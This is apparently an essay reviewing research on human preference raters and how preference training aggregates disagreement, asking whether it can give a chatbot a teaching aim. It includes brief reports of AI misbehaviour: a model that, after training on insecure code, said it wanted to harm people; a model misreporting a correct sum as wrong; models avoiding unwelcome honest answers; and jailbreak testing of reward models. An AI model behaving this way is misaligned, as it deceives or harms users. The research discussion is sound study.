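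Hannah Kirk, who led the review of 95 papers, also led the work on PRISM. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then talked to language models from a set of 21 and scored the replies on a scale. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about values or a controversial subject. The participants included groups chosen to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants came from 75 countries, but that number overstates how much of the world the data represent, because the conversations were almost entirely in English.

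Community Alignment covers fewer countries but more languages. Meta collected comparisons in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and had at least ten people judge each prompt in a shared subset. Researchers can therefore distinguish raters who are unsure from groups with opposing preferences, which they couldn't do with only one judgment per prompt.

These people differ from commercial raters in more than nationality. PRISM's participants judged replies to their own messages and were asked for their own preferences, whereas a contractor for OpenAI or Google judges replies to a stranger and follows a client's guide. In Coyne's terms, the open datasets are closer to evidence about what the public wants. They are useful for studying how people's backgrounds affect their choices, but they don't show who trained a particular chatbot, and they don't measure learning. A participant's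 education level doesn't show whether they already knew the answer to their question or understood it better afterwards.

### What companies disclose

Chalkidis used the same ten questions to examine the published documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering models released up to August 2025. The companies mostly explained the format of the ratings, such as pairs or rankings. They said much less about how they selected and trained the raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. The documents also became less informative over time, giving more space to benchmark results and new capabilities and less to how people had judged the models.

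OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, including GPT-5, add nothing about who its raters are. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it uses several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. It lists the workers' tasks, which include choosing preferred outputs, scoring outputs against criteria and trying to provoke harmful ones, but not the workers' number, countries or qualifications. In its first Gemini report, Google said that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these included collecting preferences.

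This silence protects a competitive advantage, but Chalkidis warns that it may also hide the labour involved. Hiring through intermediaries makes the raters harder to identify, because the workers may not know which company they are serving and the company may know little about them. OpenAI's 2022 figures exist only because its researchers asked their contractors directly and published the answers.

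Outsiders can learn quite a lot about the work in 2026, including some of the pay, deadlines and instructions, but very little about the people doing it. No published figures give the age, education or nationality of the current pools at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or how often their raters agree. Leaked guides and interviews can't supply these figures, because each guide comes from a single project and the interviews come only from people willing to talk to reporters.

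Writers tend to rely on old figures instead. Lodoen and Orchard, writing in 2025, state in the present tense that half of OpenAI's raters are from the Philippines or Bangladesh. This claim appears to come from the 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey in 2022, too few to show who works on projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Lodoen and Orchard also say that OpenAI's raters agreed 76% of the time, although Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6%. They describe Anthropic's 63% as agreement among workers, but the company had compared workers with its researchers.

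## Whether many raters can add up to one goal

Even a company that knew everything about its raters would still have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. This suggests an argument that preference training can't produce an intention to teach:

- Raters disagree about what good teaching is.
- The reward model pools their judgements into one score.
- A pooled score expresses no single aim.
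- A model trained on that score therefore acquires no single aim, and so no aim of teaching.

Stone and Stojnić come close to this argument when they object that reward models track the combined preferences of crowd workers. In a footnote, they recommend the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on group decisions to anyone who speaks of "shared values". Raters do disagree, and reward models do pool their choices, but a pooled score may still have an aim, and a model may be able to get an aim from something other than the score.

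### Whose aim it would be

Coyne's three roles for raters give different answers to the question of whose aim the ratings are supposed to convey.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers may overrule any rating, because a rating is correct only if it matches what they would have said. The aim of teaching would then belong to the company. If its researchers wanted pupils to get hints, a rater who kept choosing full solutions would be making mistakes.

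Majority voting can easily correct this kind of disagreement. If each rater matches the designers' judgement 75% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of five raters will match it about 90% of the time. The argument from disagreement is weak here because the raters are all trying to express one aim.

In the second role, raters provide evidence. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. Whether a hint leaves pupils able to solve the next equation is a question of fact, so the designers should choose raters who are likely to know, such as experienced teachers. Agreement among them would suggest that they are right. Whether people find a tutor's tone condescending depends on the community, so designers need a representative sample, and they should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict.

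In the third role, raters have authority. Their choices bind the designers because of who the raters are, even if they have no special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random or to represent the public, to which a company hands over part of a decision. Such a group could decide whether a chatbot should try to teach people who only asked for an answer. Checking how often its members agree would make no sense, because members of the public can be expected to disagree.

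Coyne recommends dividing what raters judge into separate questions and choosing the raters' role in each. For teaching, expert evidence could settle which kinds of help work, but the designers or the public would have to decide when a chatbot should offer them, because reasonable people will keep disagreeing about that. Coyne leaves style mostly to the company.

Mixing the roles can make the result worse. Authority and extension are incompatible, since raters selected for agreeing with the designers can't give an independent public verdict. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want whatever the evidence supports. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it is likely to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors.

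Coyne describes three ways a badly mixed process fails. In self-defeat, its parts work against each other, as when a company recruits teachers from many traditions and then averages away their differences. In fragmentation, vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. In misattribution, a company credits experts or the public with decisions it made itself. For example, a company might overrule its teachers and then advertise a tutor "trained by teachers", which would make the teachers seem partly responsible for the company's decisions.

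In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a similar choice between detailed definitions, which encode one set of beliefs in the data, and open ones, which capture many. They compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that unites people because each group gives it its own meaning. "Good teaching" could easily become another empty signifier. Two raters could agree about how pupils learn and still make opposite choices, one picking the hint because the guidelines favour hints and the other picking the solution because they would want it themselves.

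### When preferences cancel out

The argument is strongest when raters' preferences form a cycle. For example, three equally large groups of raters might compare three replies to 3x + 5 = 20: the answer, a hint, and a worked example of a similar equation.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer | Hint | Worked example |
| B | Hint | Worked example | Answer |
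| C | Worked example | Answer | Hint |

Every rater has a sensible ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. By two to one, raters prefer the answer to the hint (groups A and C), the hint to the worked example (A and B), and the worked example to the answer (B and C).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, to reproduce one of these majorities. The answer would have to score 0.69 more than the hint, the hint 0.69 more than the worked example, and the worked example 0.69 more than the answer. No three scores can meet all these conditions, because the answer would have to score about 2.08 more than itself. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although none of the pairs splits evenly.

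With equal scores, the ideal policy gives each reply as often as the starting model did, whatever the value of β. Although the raters have strong views, their combined feedback has no effect. The trained model may still have an aim, because if the starting model already tended to teach, this feedback would not change that tendency.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent cyclic majorities. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so three replies are enough to study the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, the probability of a cycle rapidly approaches one as the number of raters grows. This must also require many possible replies, because when a very large group ranks only three options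 at random, the chance of a cycle is about 9%.

A language model can write so many replies that the raters' collective preferences are likely to contain a cycle somewhere. This may not matter for teaching, because raters could have cyclic preferences among three wordings of a hint and still clearly prefer all three to the full solution.

The preferences cancel completely only if the groups are also the same size. If group A grows to 40% of the raters and the others shrink to 30% each, the majorities still form a cycle, but the fitted scores are no longer equal. The answer scores about 0.13 more than the hint, and the hint about 0.13 more than the worked example. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three replies equally often, the ideal policy gives the answer 75% of the time, the hint 20% and the worked example 5%, even though 60% of the raters prefer the worked example to the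 answer.

### When a majority takes over

Training on the preferences of raters who disagree can also produce very uniform behaviour. In the earlier calculation, the model started out equally likely to give the solution or a hint. With 60% of raters preferring the solution and β = 0.1, the trained model gave the solution about 98% of the time. If 60% had preferred the hint, it would almost always have given hints.

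A divided pool of raters can therefore train a model to behave as if they had been nearly unanimous. Someone who saw only the model could not tell that 40% of the raters had wanted something else. The minority loses nearly all its influence, and its disagreement does not make the model less consistent.

Majorities may differ by subject. If 60% of raters prefer solutions for algebra and 60% prefer hints for essays, the ideal policy would give solutions to 98% of algebra requests and hints to 98% of essay requests. A good teacher also treats subjects differently, but for a reason connected with learning, and would make exceptions for an algebra pupil who wanted to practise or a writer who only needed a spelling checked. The policy might look like a teacher's judgement, but it would make those exceptions only if a majority of raters had favoured them in similar conversations.

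Neither result settles whether the model has a teaching goal, since a fixed rule could produce the same behaviour. But the calculation does show that the model's behaviour can have a direction even when raters disagree.

### The voting rule in the reward model

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine rankings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the voting rule that preference training resembles. The paper starts from hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a lapse of attention.

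They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the other replies in a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. In the three-way cycle, each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have the same count.

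*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count overrules a majority. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two.

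If red were the hint, blue the answer and green a worked example, the hint would get the highest score even though most raters preferred the answer. This would happen only because the developer had included worked examples in the comparisons. So the developer's choice of replies to sample can determine which way of helping pupils the training favours, even if no rater changes their mind.

Arrow's theorem explains why a better formula can't remove every such problem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

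- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
- It ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.
- It doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the effect of green shows. Real reward models can do worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem about reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model, fitted in the standard way, can rank one reply below another even if every rater prefers the first.

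Groups can still have a common aim under Arrow's theorem, which shows only that no rule for combining rankings works for every possible set of them. If teachers mostly agree that a stuck beginner needs a hint, the rule has little disagreement to resolve. The theorem also matters less when raters are trying to copy the designers, because then there is only one ranking to recover.

More importantly, a reward model always produces a consistent ranking, because it ranks by numerical scores, which can't form a cycle. But that ranking may not represent the raters faithfully. In the colour example, the final order is red, blue, green, which none of the five people chose. The argument from disagreement is therefore mistaken, because raters who disagree can still produce a single aim, even if none of them shares it.

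Pooling people's choices also loses information about how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though the pupils who need it lose far more than the majority gains.

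The same problem could affect hints. If a hint lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 users in 100 and raises it by ten points for the other 20, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but the hint still loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on people's choices can always recover the average benefit. They also warn that the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last.

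Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to study what happens when a developer pools two standards. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers fitted reward models to each set of choices separately and to both together, then tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies.

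| Data used for the reward model | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but lost some of its caution. Pooling raters who reward quick answers with raters who reward learning might similarly produce a compromise, with the model following one standard on some prompts and the other on the rest.

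Developers can at least detect such conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. In one version, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A developer could use this method to find prompts where raters disagree about hints, then decide how to handle them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* stresses that the developer makes a decision either way, because every training objective of this kind contains a rule for combining preferences.

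### Ratings without a preference behind them

The argument assumes that raters who disagree want different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that every rater wants something in particular. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

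The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM, whose participants scored chatbots' replies. They found 683 pairs of almost identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

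Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that another 14 reflected one made up on the spot. Only one case seemed to come from a genuine view that had not yet settled. The researchers had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

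In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

The last finding means that the inconsistent ratings did not just cancel out, but it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts were better. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent, so the filter may have partly selected for harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They found no personal characteristics that developers could use to screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, and they argue against blaming inattention alone, since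 raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

Nobody has run the same test on judgements of teaching, but raters' choices between a hint and a solution seem likely to be unstable. The same rater may prefer the hint when thinking of a struggling pupil and the solution when thinking of someone in a hurry. A consistent rater can also answer a different question from the one the developer meant. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "complete" will reward solutions every time, and a consistency test won't detect the misreading.

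Unstable ratings weaken a signal more often than they destroy it. If half the raters choose at random and the other half split 60/40 for the solution, the total is 55/45. At β = 0.1, a model that starts evenly balanced would then give the solution 88% of the time, compared with 98% without the random choices. But if the unstable choices favor one reply, they can change which reply gets more votes, and the model will then learn a preference that depends on the wording of a question.

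### A teacher from the training text

Another reply to the argument is that raters don't have to supply the aim. Pretraining text already contains many teachers, real and fictional, and feedback might only have to select one of them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general version of this idea. To predict a story or a forum discussion, a language model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. In this account, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute goals to this character, even if it is risky to attribute them to the underlying model.

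Some researchers suggest asking what sort of character would have given each reply that training rewards. Some treat this as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the replies are evidence about who is speaking. Suppose an obliging expert gives the answer 80% of the time and a hint 20% of the time, while a strict tutor does the reverse. If the rewarded replies consist of six answers and four hints, they are 16 times as likely to have come from the expert as from the tutor, assuming the two were equally likely at the start.

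Another possibility is a flexible tutor, who gives hints to stuck pupils and answers to pupils checking their work, and gets this right 80% of the time. If all four hints went to stuck pupils and all six answers to pupils who were checking, the replies are 256 times more likely to come from the flexible tutor than from the obliging expert. A mixed record can therefore be evidence of a single teacher, provided that the mixture depends on what the pupils need. If it depends only on which rater judged the conversation, the flexible tutor has no such advantage.

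Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this Bayesian picture too strong, but several experiments support the broader account. Other researchers had found that training a model to write unrequested insecure code could lead it to say it wanted to harm people in unrelated conversations, which fits the account because a malicious character would do both. When the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, the model did not start saying such things, since an obedient character would also write the code on request.

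This finding suggests a difficulty for tutoring modes. If training rewards hints only when the model is told to act as a tutor, the hints are evidence of a character who follows instructions, but they give little evidence of whether that character cares if pupils learn.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and pushing the activity along one of them strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted from a model early in pretraining still steer the finished chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe another direction, which separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before chat training and places the Assistant close to helpful human professionals.

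In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, which gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. The assistants still took on traits from characters they resembled. If the same is true of teaching, stories about devoted teachers might influence a chatbot even if no rater had ever rewarded it for giving a hint.

Other evidence suggests a less unified character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, which may make it a patchwork of existing behaviours with values nobody intended. Models also contradict themselves in ways that people rarely do. Marks and colleagues give the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then took that back. They attribute this to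 the model failing to combine conflicting ideas about the Assistant.

They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. They discuss the possibility that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas. A company that rewarded engagement might produce a model that switches characters until the user responds, although none of those characters wants to keep the user engaged. In teaching, such a mechanism would select a patient tutor when a prompt mentions homework and an obliging expert when the pupil complains. The tutor might have a teaching goal while it was speaking, but the chatbot as a whole would have no commitment to teaching.

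The persona account therefore only partly answers the argument from disagreement. It explains how a model could acquire an aim that its raters never agreed on, but not why that aim would be teaching. The training text also contains consultants, customer service agents and people who write answer keys, and feedback that rewards helpfulness in general doesn't particularly favor teachers over these other roles.

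### Whether trained models have consistent preferences

If pooled feedback kept models from acquiring stable aims, chatbots should have incoherent preferences. Three studies from 2026 tested this in different ways and found different results.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start work on whichever they chose. In one experiment, the tasks were questions, mostly taken from the website Quora. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The models also had similar preferences, which is not an obvious result of pooling feedback from different companies' raters.

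Some of these preferences matter for teaching. Requests to explain a concept were among the models' favourite kinds of question, well ahead of requests for recommendations or ethical judgements. But all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's estimate, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A model used as a tutor may therefore favour explaining concepts but be reluctant to correct a student.

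Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) say in *Incoherent Values?* that the absence of cycles is a fairly weak test. They tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when an option gets better or worse. They used seven versions of each of 100 statements describing an outcome, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers a pupil understanding one equation to the pupil receiving a small prize, its preference should be at least as strong when the pupil would understand a whole chapter.

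GPT-5.4 kept to the expected order in 41.3% of these series, and in 58.6% when it could reason before choosing. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results still show that a model can rank fixed options consistently without a stable attitude to what makes them good. A teaching goal requires such an attitude, because the tutor has to recognise when pupils it has never met understand more or less.

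In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition.

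Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since text written with an added plain instruction to make an effort was preferred 76.8% of the time. The promises concerned events outside the conversation, whereas a tutor's pupil is part of it, so the result may not carry over to lessons. But it is a reason not to infer a teaching goal from a model's questionnaire answers, because a model could always rank "the pupil understands" above "the pupil is pleased" and still write no better a hint for a pupil who was stuck.

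## How raters' backgrounds and opinions change a model

Researchers can test whether it matters who the raters are by training copies of one model on ratings from different groups and keeping everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with raters who differed in politics, ethnicity and gender. The raters' group made a small but measurable difference to the models.

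### Changing only the raters

The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five replies to prompts about gender, written by a chatbot without the usual safety training. They rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

The groups judged somewhat differently. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating a reply above a given level of toxicity, a man had about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, if a White rater had a 50% chance, a Black rater had about a 59% chance, and if a liberal had a 50% chance, a conservative had about a 56% chance. Ali and colleagues report these gaps as 18%, 44% and 27%, but those are changes in the odds, which make the gaps look larger. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement within the groups on toxicity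 was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation. For each comparison, they used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each one showed emotional awareness. In a check on 50 replies, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

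| What the researchers changed | What they measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ones | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority verdict | Toxicity | −0.084 |
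| Every rating instead of unanimous verdicts only | Toxicity | −0.203 |

A model trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware replies in every 100 than one trained on conservatives' ratings. A model trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than one trained on men's. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the score by 24 points compared with no training, which is about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. The ethnic comparison is based on the least data, because only 138 participants were Black.

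Black and conservative raters gave the replies higher marks for emotional awareness than White and liberal raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps raters who approve of most replies give a model less help in telling good ones from bad. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal raters. The original groups did not rate the trained models, so we can't tell which group's feedback produced the better model by that group's own standards.

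Models trained only on toxicity ratings also became more emotionally aware, by 0.068, so feedback can change qualities that raters weren't judging. Whether women or men had rated toxicity made no significant difference to the models' emotional awareness, and which group's ratings of emotional awareness the researchers used made no significant difference to toxicity.

How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than which group the raters belonged to. The amount of data may explain part of this, because a majority vote reduces about three ratings per reply to one verdict, and raters were unanimous on only about 15% of replies. But averaging the ratings also leaves one number per reply, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). Unlike a majority vote, an average gives some weight to the rater who disagreed. The comparison of rating scales is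 less reliable, because the researchers made the two-point ratings by merging answers on the five-point scale and dropping the neutral ones.

None of these models learned from the helpfulness ratings, which come closest to judgements of teaching. Even those ratings would be a poor measure of teaching, because the instructions defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance, a definition that favours a full solution over a hint.

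### Whose opinions models reflected

Most evidence on this subject comes from comparing finished models with opinion polls. In the best-known early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the percentages of people who chose them, in the whole sample and in each of 60 groups.

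A score of 1 means that the model's distribution of answers matches the group's exactly. The score falls with how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to produce a match. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, a group splits evenly between the first two, and the model always picks the first. Half the model's probability would have to move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

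The table compares models from two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, before and after training on human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI, before | OpenAI, after | AI21, before | AI21, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

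OpenAI's davinci model, which had no feedback training, matched the opinions of poorer people better than those of richer people, and matched liberals and conservatives about equally. The later model, text-davinci-003, matched richer people and liberals better. AI21's model changed much less and still matched poorer people best.

After OpenAI's training, the model matched liberals' opinions less well than before, and it matched other groups' even less well. It would therefore be misleading to say that the training gave it liberals' opinions. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave over 99% of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree with one another. Its answers were also closer to conservatives' on some topics, such as religion.

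Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions the model matched best resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and educated. They warned against using this resemblance to infer who the model's raters were, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its commercial models or disclosed who the raters were. The resemblance is also loose, since many of InstructGPT's raters were from Southeast Asia and Pew polled only people in the United States.

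Newer models show a similar political lean. On nearly the same questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). Other gaps can almost disappear when researchers ask models to state how people's answers would be distributed, as in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025). Claude 3.5 scored between 92.1 and 92.6 out of 100 for every age group, while the small open model OLMo 2 scored 68.9 for the youngest and 62.1 for the oldest. These scores measure how well a model describes a group's opinions, so they are weak evidence of the model's default opinions.

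*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites research which found that most models favour certain policies, but found too little evidence that they have a consistent political worldview.

### Opinions in the reward model

Developers fit reward models directly to raters' choices, so these models are closer to the raters than finished chatbots are. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to opinion questions, converted the scores to percentages and compared these with people's answers.

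How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On the questions drawn from PRISM, the best scored 0.930 for all respondents together and the worst 0.732. But the models tended to match the same groups better. When groups were ranked by how well each model matched them on the Pew questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, nearly the opposite of what Santurkar's team found for OpenAI's tuned models. Telling the reward models to adopt a group's perspective didn't remove the differences.

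A reward model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly even percentages, so it will seem to match any group whose members are divided, regardless of what it has learned about their opinions.

A reward model's values may also come from the language model it is built on, rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

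The researchers found the same pattern in ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models already differed in this way after pretraining.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 preferences largely removed it, but didn't close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen. One pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, though their training method may have helped preserve the difference.

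These tests mostly used one-word answers, and nobody has checked whether starting models also differ in how they score hints. But the experiment shows that two developers could buy the same ratings from the same people and still reward different things.

### Who asks, and who chooses

Raters who write their own prompts also affect the data by choosing what to discuss. In PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with chatbots, women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains that these differences make groups hard to compare. If men ask more about aliens and a model answers those questions badly, men will give it lower scores even if they have the same tastes as women.

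The team reduced this problem by using equal numbers of neutral, value-laden and controversial conversations from each participant. Some models still ranked very differently by region. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, one Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants who asked the same question also scored the replies differently, as religious and irreligious participants did when they asked whether God exists.

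Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when only some people are asked. They repeatedly drew a panel of participants, picked the model the panel rated highest on average, and measured how much others liked it. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that people as a whole liked less than the ones representative panels picked. Compared with representative panels, All-White panels picked models that the population as a whole liked slightly more but non-White participants liked less. Even the most popular model was a person's first choice among four only 45% of the time. These panels chose between finished models, so the simulation shows that the choice of raters can affect which model is picked, but it doesn't measure how their ratings would change a model in training.

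A rater's demographic group nevertheless predicts their judgement only weakly. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity how harmful they found AI-generated images. In a random pairing, a woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. A developer who recruited equal numbers from each group would therefore still need many people in each.

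### Raters and other causes

If a model's answers are closer to one group's after feedback training than before, the raters didn't necessarily cause the change. The example answers, instructions and prompts that developers chose may have caused it.

Training text is one likely cause of models' political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the open datasets it examined. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left, and attributed this to training text without testing the explanation. A lean shared by models from many companies fits a common source such as the web better than it fits separate pools of raters, but the companies also give their raters similar aims, which could also produce a shared lean.

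Those aims could be enough by themselves to make a model lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to meet the usual standards of alignment will inevitably do so. If so, replacing the raters would change little as long as the new ones followed the same instructions. Further training can also have side effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, models trained on left-leaning material about economics or music also changed their answers about gun policy and family life.

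Preference data can still outweigh what a model learned earlier. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two small models on preferences that consistently favoured left-wing or right-wing answers. On most issues the models moved in the intended direction, and the shift to the right was larger because they had started on the left. But when they wrote freely, almost all the trained versions still leaned left. Real raters' preferences are also much less consistent than data selected to favour one side.

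The experiment by Ali and colleagues is the best evidence that raters themselves affect a model, because it kept the starting models, the pool of prompts and the training method the same. It doesn't show why the groups differ, because the researchers couldn't assign people to a political party at random, and liberals and conservatives may also differ in age, country or education. The effect might be smaller at a company that tells its raters in detail what to prefer. No experiment has varied the raters, the starting text and the instructions together, so nobody yet knows what share of a commercial model's opinions comes from raters.

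### Groups that want different teaching

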